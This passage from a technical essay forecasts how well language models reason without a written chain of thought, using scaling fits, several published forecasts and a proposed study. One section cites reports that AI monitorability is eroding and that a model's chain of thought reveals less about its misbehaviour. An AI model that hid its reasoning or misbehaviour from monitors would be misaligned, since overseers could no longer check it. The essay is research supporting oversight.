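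A miss of 12 points doesn't refute the line. Three scores leave only one degree of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 12.71. The standard error of the prediction is 9.3 points, which puts the interval at −69% to 167%. Davinci could not have scored outside that range. If the straight line were correct and the errors normal, a miss of 12 points or more would happen about 42% of the time.

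A more useful test is to compare the line with a cruder forecast, such as that davinci would do no better than curie. On the default prompt, the crude forecast of 29% is more accurate than the line's 49%. An S-curve from 0% to 100%, fitted to the same three models, is the least accurate, at 62%. But this ranking depends on the prompt, as the other formats without a worked example show.

| Format | "Same as curie" | Straight line | Davinci's actual score |
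|---|---|---|---|
| Simple v2 (default) | 29% | 49% | 37% |
| Strong CoT | 20% | 27% | 42% |
| Weak CoT | 19% | 30% | 34% |
| Simple v1 | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| Python | 7% | 14% | 19% |
| Average of the five | 18% | 29% | 32% |

The line beats the crude forecast in the other four formats, and its predictions in all four are too low rather than too high. It misses by an average of 8 points across all five formats, compared with 14 for the crude forecast.

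The default format gives an inaccurate forecast because of curie's score. A forecast for davinci gives the three smaller models' scores weights of −1.22, 0.21 and 2.01 (for curie), so any error in curie's score is doubled. Curie did unusually well with Simple v2. If it had scored 5 points lower, the prediction would have been 39%, almost exactly right. Averaging the formats before fitting the line reduces the effect of this luck, and the resulting prediction is only 3 points too low.

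This is mildly encouraging for extrapolation, since davinci is 26 times the size of curie and the line still did better than assuming no growth. However, if davinci happens to be a good model for its size, that same luck improves the results in all five rows.

### A forecast that failed, and by how much

In January 2023, Leo Gao forecast that models would keep struggling to combine facts. He could not have tuned this forecast to Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Pro, because neither existed yet. Both models passed the easier of his two tests, the sum about uranium and Euler, but how badly the forecast failed depends on exactly what he was forecasting.

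The rules are in Manifold's *Will a big transformer LM compose these facts without chain of thought by 2026?* The model had to be recognisably a transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It had to answer correctly at temperature 0, where it always picks the likeliest next piece of text. Developers must not have trained it on examples of combining unrelated facts, and the prompt could not contain any. People were also asked not to post the answer in the comments, in case it ended up in a model's training data.

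A single question is a poor test of a general ability. In the comments, one person reported that an early version of Google's Gemini got the sum right, and did so again with gold and Einstein in place of uranium and Euler. Someone replied with another pair of facts, no harder than the first, on which the same model wasn't close. Another commenter found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistently off by one, which counts as a failure under the rules.

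A further reply, apparently from Gao, set a much higher standard. If a model is about 99% accurate on the facts and 99% accurate on the arithmetic, it should be about 98% accurate on questions that combine the two. 96% would be acceptable, but 70% would mean something was wrong.

Neither model clearly meets that standard. Greenblatt wrote a set of similar sums, and Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of them right when the prompt included ten worked examples and repeated the question five times. Gao's rules forbid the examples. Without them, Opus 4.5 still got 84.7%, but with neither the examples nor the repeats it got only 64.7%. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0%. Greenblatt argues that some of the similar questions will inevitably be harder than the original, so a lower average is not surprising.

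In the harder test question, the model had to name the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. To answer, it must recall two numbers, add them, and then recall which element matches the sum.

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Gao's easier question | 100% | 100% |
| Similar sums | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Gao's harder question | 0% | 80% |
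| Similar questions that end in an element | 7.3% | 36.0% |

Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 80% with filler numbers after the question, but 20% without them. Greenblatt also couldn't follow the temperature rule exactly, because at temperature 0 Gemini always began to reason in writing. When Greenblatt set the temperature to 0.3 and discarded the replies that contained reasoning, Gemini was right 8 times out of 8.

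Greenblatt concluded that both questions should resolve as "yes", which seems fair on their literal wording. Gao was wrong that models would keep failing at simple sums of facts. But the forecast had not clearly failed by the deadline if it is read more strictly, as predicting that models would combine facts noticeably less reliably than they recall them.

Traders on Manifold were unsure too. An undated copy of the market's page shows a 49% chance that a model would succeed. It is probably the older of two copies, since it shows less trading. The other copy, which includes Greenblatt's results, shows 90%.

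This forecast was too low, but forecasters have also expected too much progress, as Meinke and Evans did with the GPT-3 models and the statements about teachers.

### Two hops, three hops and the choice of facts

Greenblatt's main dataset tests more broadly whether models can combine facts. Each question first requires the model to recall a whole number, such as the age at which Tupac Shakur died. A second step uses that number to ask for another fact, such as who was Miss America in the year 1900 plus that number. Some questions add a third or fourth step. The model must begin its reply with the final answer, or the reply is marked wrong.

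GPT-4's score fell from 9.7% on two-hop questions to 3.9% on three-hop questions. The table compares the two strongest models for which Greenblatt gives detailed figures. The filler is the numbers from 1 to 300. The third row uses a smaller set of question types that Greenblatt thought models would know better.

| | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hops, no filler | 17% | 46% | 29 points |
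| Two hops, with filler | 31% | 60% | 29 points |
| Two hops, more familiar facts, with filler | 52% | 53% | 1 point |
| Three hops, no filler | 5% | 18% | 13 points |
| Three hops, with filler | 7% | 34% | 27 points |

On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance.

The third row should worry a forecaster most, because a different choice of facts nearly erased a 29-point lead even though the models and the number of hops were the same. Greenblatt tentatively suggests that Gemini 3 Pro is much better at recalling obscure award winners. If so, part of its lead in the main test reflects better memory, which also grows with model size but is not the ability in question. Greenblatt also says that Gemini's results can be erratic.

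Memory can't fully explain the results, though. Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single questions correctly, and 96.8% of the multi-hop questions when it could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, it scored below Opus 4's 31% on two-hop questions. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) also found that modern models can know two facts separately and still fail to combine them. The paper treats it as an open question whether models that answer correctly work through the intermediate step.

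To keep Gemini 3 Pro from reasoning in writing, Greenblatt wrote the start of each reply, showed the model 20 example questions with immediate answers, and capped its replies at 20 tokens. This unusual setup may have lowered its scores. Undetected reasoning would have raised them, but Greenblatt put the chance of a significant overestimate at a little under 10%. An overestimate seems unlikely partly because Gemini scored at chance on the four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made easy.

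Suppose a forecaster had known only the two-hop scores of GPT-4, released in March 2023, and Opus 4, released in May 2025. A straight line through them predicts a score of about 36% for a model released in November 2025 (own calculation). Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 were both released that month. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% and Opus 4.5 scored below 31%, so the prediction was far too low for Gemini 3 Pro and too high for Opus 4.5.

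These questions use facts from pretraining rather than facts invented for fine-tuning, so Gemini 3 Pro's 60% can't confirm or refute the 10.5-point slope from the GPT-3 models. Testing that slope would require teaching a new model about Pangolin and the other chatbots.

Natural facts also allow the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues described. A newer model has usually been trained on more text, which is more likely to contain a question's subject and answer together. Greenblatt's odd combinations make this unlikely for now. To keep it unlikely, Greenblatt removed the finished questions from the public code and asked readers not to post them.

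### How long a task models can do without writing

Another way to track reasoning without a chain of thought is the 50% time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that a model gets right half the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (2025), Greenblatt estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 on maths problems, and found that the horizon had been doubling every nine months. The human times are Opus 4.5's estimates of how long each problem would take a typical entrant in the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

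The trend makes a prediction that newer models can test. If *t* is the number of months since Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, then

*horizon* = 3.5 × 2^(*t*/9) minutes

which gives about 9 minutes for early December 2026 (own calculation).

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have beaten this comfortably. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because few of the test tasks are hard enough to show the model's limit. The same post cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes, which is based only on maths.

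| Horizon | When Greenblatt's trend would reach it (own calculation) |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | October 2026 |
| 15 minutes | June 2027 |
| 30 minutes | March 2028 |
| 40 minutes | July 2028 |

If the 30-minute estimate is right, the horizon on maths problems has doubled about every four months since Opus 4.5, rather than every nine. That calculation compares models from two companies on different problems, and a different way of estimating human times could account for some of the gap. The lowest estimate, 8 minutes, fits the old trend. But the central estimates are two to four times what the trend predicts, and a forecaster who relied on the trend would probably have predicted horizons this long more than a year too late.

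The UK AI Security Institute had a similar surprise. In May 2026, it described how the foundations of AI oversight were likely to erode, then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, as the institute expected, but that some are weakening faster than it anticipated.

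OpenAI's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion. The system card quoted in *astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' chains of thought did. This is weaker evidence about out-of-context reasoning, because a model can leave something out of its chain of thought without being any better at working it out without writing it down.

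### Pretraining loss as a better predictor

The missed trend may reflect how models gain the ability to reason without a chain of thought. In their OpenAI study, Wang, Low and colleagues linked this ability to lower perplexity and found that some changes to a model's architecture improve it. They distinguish it from controllability, which is how well a model can control what its chain of thought shows, and which can increase with reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models. A forecast of out-of-context reasoning should therefore depend mostly on pretraining and architecture, and less on the later training that has made models so much better at long written reasoning.

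OpenAI's published losses fit this account. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz points out that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and then a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. If other companies' pretraining followed a similar course, Greenblatt fitted the nine-month doubling to an unusually slow period, and its predictions for 2026 were bound to be too low.

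The loss figures also have problems. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into the pieces a model reads, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits it measured the loss on a small amount of text.

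Changes in architecture also complicate the forecast. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that perplexity and reasoning without a chain of thought are strongly correlated, but also cites a news report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which runs text through some of the same layers more than once. Looping could help with two-hop questions, because a model that finds the first fact too late to use it in one pass through the layers could use it in the next. If the report is right, part of Astra's jump comes from a design change that nobody could have predicted from trends in size or loss among earlier models.

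A strong correlation is also less convincing when both quantities improve over time, since almost any two measures of AI progress would be correlated. OpenAI's models allow a better test because their perplexity stayed roughly flat for the three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If perplexity is what matters, GPT-5.2 should do little better than GPT-4's 9.7% on Greenblatt's two-hop questions, under the same conditions and without written reasoning. A score of 40% would mean that something other than perplexity had improved the ability.

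## Write the forecast and plan the study that would narrow it

The prediction that larger models will be better at out-of-context reasoning combines several claims, which need separate forecasts because the support for them varies widely. The chatbot experiment is good evidence that scores rise with size among models like those tested. It is weaker evidence about the score of one larger model, and weaker still about the size at which scores pass a threshold. It provides almost no evidence about reasoning from facts in real pretraining data.

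### Four forecasts, from best to worst supported

All the forecasts in the table are for the one-hop chatbot test, with the original questions and grading, 300 wordings of each description, and demonstrations of the other three chatbots. The first three expire at the end of 2027 and the last at the end of 2029. A forecast is void if nobody has run the experiment by its expiry date.

| Claim | Forecast | Probability |
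|---|---|---|
| Direction within the tested range | A line fitted to the seven Qwen 2.5 base models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) slopes upwards, using each model's average over Simple v1, Simple v2 and Python | 90% |
| Score of one larger model | LLaMA-1 65B averages more than 35% with Simple v2 | 30% |
| Size at which a threshold is crossed | The smallest LLaMA-1 model to average more than 35% has 30 billion parameters; 65 billion; no LLaMA-1 model does | 15%; 20%; 65% |
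| Behaviour in real pretraining | A developer puts the documents into the pretraining data of at least five sizes of a new family, and the fitted line slopes upwards | 65% |

The first forecast is the safest. Every Qwen 2.5 size falls within the range of GPT-3 sizes, so the forecast extrapolates only from one model family to another.

The second starts from the average of the two known LLaMA-1 scores, 22.7%, and adds 8.7 points for the larger size, assuming GPT-3's slope. This gives 31%, with an 80% interval of 21% to 42% if LLaMA-1 scores scatter as much as GPT-3 scores do (own calculation). The third spreads the same uncertainty over the two untested LLaMA-1 sizes.

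The 65% estimate for real pretraining is mostly judgement. Berglund and colleagues point out that a larger and more varied training set could make the task harder, because the model has more to search through, or easier, because the model stores the facts in a richer body of knowledge.

A forecast about two-hop questions would also have to specify the kind of intermediate answer. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found that the best models could combine two facts without written reasoning 80% of the time when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5% of the time when it was a year.

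The usual measure of a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a forecaster has to average less than that to be useful.

Numerical forecasts need a different rule. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models could predict the rest of a training run from its first fifth. Each forecast gave a 10%, 50% and 90% quantile, and the researchers compared the median's error with that of simply repeating the last observed value. For a single new model, the equivalent is

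*skill* = 1 − |*ŷ* − *y*| / |*y*₀ − *y*|

where *ŷ* is the median forecast, *y* the actual score and *y*₀ the score of the largest model already tested. A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and a negative skill is worse than assuming no growth. The straight-line forecast for davinci with the default prompt missed by 12 points, against 8 for assuming no growth, so its skill was −0.5.

### The size at which a model would score 90%

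To find the size at which the GPT-3 line reaches 90%, a forecaster has to turn the equation round:

*x*₉₀ = *x̄* + (0.90 − *ȳ*)/*b* = 0.682 + 0.675/0.105 ≈ 7.14

Since *x* is the logarithm of the size in billions, this is about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ parameters, nearly 80,000 times the size of davinci. (All calculations about this threshold are own calculations.)

The slope is in the denominator, so uncertainty about it greatly widens the forecast. With the centre of the fit held fixed, the top of the slope's 95% interval, 0.194, gives about 14.5 trillion parameters, or 13 trillion if ada had 0.4 billion parameters rather than 0.35 billion. The bottom of the interval, 0.015, gives about 10⁵⁴ parameters, so the range has no practical upper limit.

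This range is too narrow, because the height of the line is also uncertain. Including this uncertainty lowers the bottom of the range to about 12 trillion. A single model that was unusually good for its size could plausibly reach 90% at about 7 trillion.

Other reasonable choices of curve or prompt change the central estimate by orders of magnitude. The S-curve from 0% to 100% reaches 90% at 2 × 10¹⁵ parameters, and the S-curve that levels off at 40% never does. With the Python prompt, the straight line reaches 90% at about 10²¹ parameters.

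A forecast is much easier to use if it gives the probability that a model of a particular size will pass, rather than a range with no upper end. For a GPT-3 model a hundred times as large as davinci, the probability of scoring at least 90% is about 4% with the straight line, 9% with the full S-curve and zero with the S-curve that levels off.

### Why dates are less certain still

Turning a size into a date requires a second forecast, of how fast models grow:

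*date* = *T*₀ + log₁₀(*N*\*/*N*₀)/*g*

*N*\* is the threshold size, *N*₀ is the size of the largest model at time *T*₀, and *g* is the number of tenfold increases per year. Starting from GPT-3 in 2020, a model with 1.4 × 10¹⁶ parameters would arrive around 2030 if the largest models grew tenfold every two years, and around 2040 if they grew tenfold every four years. Both calculations take *N*\* as known and leave out better training methods and the fact that some newer models are smaller than their predecessors.

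A trend fitted directly to dates avoids the conversion but still depends on the choice of curve. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates 50% time horizons for AI agents. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed these estimates, fitting four curves that matched the past about equally well and using them to forecast when the horizon would reach 125 years. With steady exponential growth, the average forecast was July 2032, with a 95% interval of June 2031 to October 2033. With accelerating growth, it was December 2029, with an interval of July 2028 to March 2032. The curve with a ceiling almost never reached 125 years. According to the analysis, its intervals are too narrow because they treat the human task times as exact.

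### What a prediction interval leaves out

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Fit Better*, split the uncertainty of a forecast into two parts:

*V* = Σ *w*ₖ*s*ₖ² + Σ *w*ₖ(*ŷ*ₖ − *ŷ*)²

Each plausible fit *k* has a weight *w*ₖ, a forecast *ŷ*ₖ and a standard error *s*ₖ, and *ŷ* is the weighted average forecast. The first sum is the uncertainty within each fit, and the second is the disagreement between fits. An ordinary prediction interval covers only the first.

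For a GPT-3 model ten times the size of davinci, the four curves tried earlier predict 49%, 56%, 39% and 33%. Weighted equally, these predictions have a standard deviation of 8.9 points (own calculation), more than the straight line's standard error of 7.1. The weights are arbitrary, so a forecaster should also report the range.

Social scientists call this kind of reporting multiverse analysis. *IPMAN* (2026) quotes the original definition, which is to repeat an analysis on every data set that reasonable processing choices could produce. The paper distinguishes this from extreme bounds analysis, which looks for the smallest and largest estimates. Each row of the table changes one choice and leaves the rest at their defaults.

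| Choice | Alternatives | Forecast at ten times davinci |
|---|---|---|
| None (95% prediction interval) | Default prompt, recipe and straight line | 19% to 80% |
| Prompt | The three formats that best fit the definition | 26% to 49% |
| Curve | Straight line, two S-curves, one step | 33% to 56% |
| Tasks | With or without the fixed sentence | 36% to 49% |
| Recipe | 300 paraphrases, without demonstrations | At most 27% |
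| Fine-tuning service | Hidden settings | Cannot be calculated |
| Model family | Another family on the same test | Too few sizes to calculate |

The upper limit for the recipe assumes that no smaller model would beat davinci's 17% (own calculation). The last two rows belong in the table even without numbers, since leaving them out would suggest that those choices don't matter.

*Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) points out that the alternatives must all estimate the same quantity. Strong CoT therefore doesn't belong in the prompt row, because it allows written reasoning, and the recipe and task rows are relevant only to a forecast about the general ability. The paper also notes that a range hides how uncertain each estimate is. For example, Simple v1's forecast of 36% has an interval of 25% to 46%, which is far narrower than the default's.

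Changing one choice at a time can also understate the total range. Python without the fixed sentence might give a forecast well below 26%, but Berglund and colleagues published scores for individual tasks only with the default prompt.

METR (2026) is a good example for this kind of report to follow. It recalculated the 50% time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with about a dozen curve-fitting methods, and the results varied by a factor of about 1.5. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut the estimate from about 12 hours to 7. Most of the reasonable alternatives stayed within the original confidence interval, which often extended by a factor of two in each direction. METR still published them, so readers can see which choices matter. The chatbot forecast differs because the recipe and service could change it by amounts nobody has measured.

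### What more models would buy

Suppose researchers could test more GPT-3 sizes, evenly spaced on a log scale between ada and davinci, and the scatter around the line stayed at 4.2 points. The table shows the 95% confidence margin on either side of the estimate (own calculations).

| Models | Margin for the slope (points per tenfold increase) | Margin for a new model ten times the largest size (points) |
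|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.0 | 29 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 21 |
| 8 | 4.1 | 15 |
| 16 | 2.7 | 11 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 8 |

Adding a fifth model cuts the forecast's margin by 8 points, mostly because the multiplier falls from 4.30 to 3.18. Going from eight models to sixteen cuts it by only 4 points. The margin can't fall below 8 points however many models are added, because the model being forecast will have its own deviation from the line.

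In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024) fitted more than 1,000 trends using data from 485 models and concluded that five models are "a safe bet". That advice is for pretraining loss, which they could measure many times during each training run. They also found that one unusual model, such as Pythia 2.8B, can spoil a fit, and that checking the fit on the other small models doesn't reveal the problem. They recommend training more sizes instead of repeating one size with several seeds.

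The floor of 8 points depends on the scatter, which we can estimate only roughly from four models. Averaging over five prompt formats reduced the estimated scatter to 1 point. If that estimate is right, the floor for the averaged score is 2 points, so testing more prompts could help as much as testing more models.

### The study

Qwen 2.5 is a suitable main family because it has seven open sizes and reaches 72 billion parameters. Pythia would be a good second family. It has eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and its developers trained them all on the same data in the same order. A second family helps show whether a trend is limited to one developer's models. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were better at ignoring false claims in a prompt but more prone to copying irrelevant words from it, and both trends appeared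 in Pythia and in another open family, Cerebras-GPT.

At each size, the study would use the recipes proposed earlier: five paraphrase counts, each with and without demonstrations, and three seeds. That makes 30 fine-tuning runs per size, or 450 across both families. Every fine-tuned model would answer the questions in every prompt format, which requires no further training. The study should keep the seven original tasks and add some that are unlikely to appear in the pretraining data. Berglund and colleagues suggest this as a harder test, because GPT-3 could already answer in German.

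The researchers would have to tune the training settings separately for each size and recipe, using chatbots that are not in the test. Lourie and colleagues calculate that the gap between the best setting found and the best possible one shrinks roughly as

*gap* ∝ *M*^(−2/*γ*)

where *M* is the number of randomly chosen settings and *γ* is the number of settings that effectively matter. By their calculation, which ignores noise between runs, 100 tries with two such settings are about as good as 14 with one or 858 with three. It therefore makes sense to fix the batch size and the number of passes in advance, and try 14 learning rates for each size and recipe.

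Before anyone fine-tunes the largest model in each family, the forecasters should publish their 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for its score. They should also register the test questions, the curves they will fit and any rule for excluding models. Zhao and colleagues published digital fingerprints of their main test sets, which would reveal any later change. Exclusion rules matter because several scaling studies dropped data points before fitting, in one case the smallest models, according to the survey *(Mis)Fitting* (2025). Only 29 of 51 papers reported how they used results from partly finished training runs.

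The held-out test will be informative only if the scatter is small. With a scatter of 4.2 points, the forecast for Qwen 2.5 72B from the six smaller models would have a margin of 16 points, but at GPT-3's slope the model would gain less than 4 points over the 32-billion-parameter model (own calculations). If averaging over formats cuts the scatter to 1 point, the margin falls to about 4 points. The researchers should publish the result whatever it is, then add the 72B model to the fit before forecasting larger models.

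### Cost, and decisions that cannot wait

The study needs little computing because the models already exist. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. If the documents average 100 tokens, all the runs, including those for tuning, would need about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations (own calculation). One Nvidia H100 chip could do that in about a day and a half at 40% of its peak speed, although loading and testing the models would take extra time. Most of the expense would be researchers' time.

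Testing the fourth forecast would take far more compute, because someone would have to pretrain a new family of models. Most of that compute would go to the largest model. If the amount of training text grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, as Lourie and colleagues point out. If the sizes span a factor of 500, a family of four models takes 1.02 times as much compute as its largest member alone, and a family of sixteen takes 1.8 times as much (own calculation).

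Two methods could reduce the compute needed for pretraining. Nezhurina and colleagues reached the same conclusions with 98% less compute by using a constant learning rate, which let them train each model size once instead of once for every amount of data. Li, Li and colleagues choose each new run by how much it should improve the forecast relative to the compute it uses. Their method was often almost as accurate as the full set of runs, with about 10% of the training budget. Both results come from ordinary scaling studies, so the savings may be smaller for out-of-context reasoning.

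Developers may have to decide how to test or monitor a model before any of these results are available, and a wide forecast can be enough for that. Suppose that if a model scores above 50%, skipping a precaution does ten times as much harm as taking it, and that otherwise skipping it does no harm. The developer should then take the precaution if the probability of a score above 50% is more than 10%. For a GPT-3 model ten times davinci's size, that probability is about 47% with the straight line and 66% with the full S-curve, but 5% or less with the two curves that flatten out (own calculation). Even a developer who gave the flattening curves three quarters of the weight would put the probability above 10%.

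If the precaution cost half as much as the damage, the developer would need a probability above 50% to justify it, and the choice of curve would determine whether the forecast passed that threshold. It would then be sensible to fine-tune the new model itself on the chatbot documents before release and measure its score, which requires no extrapolation.
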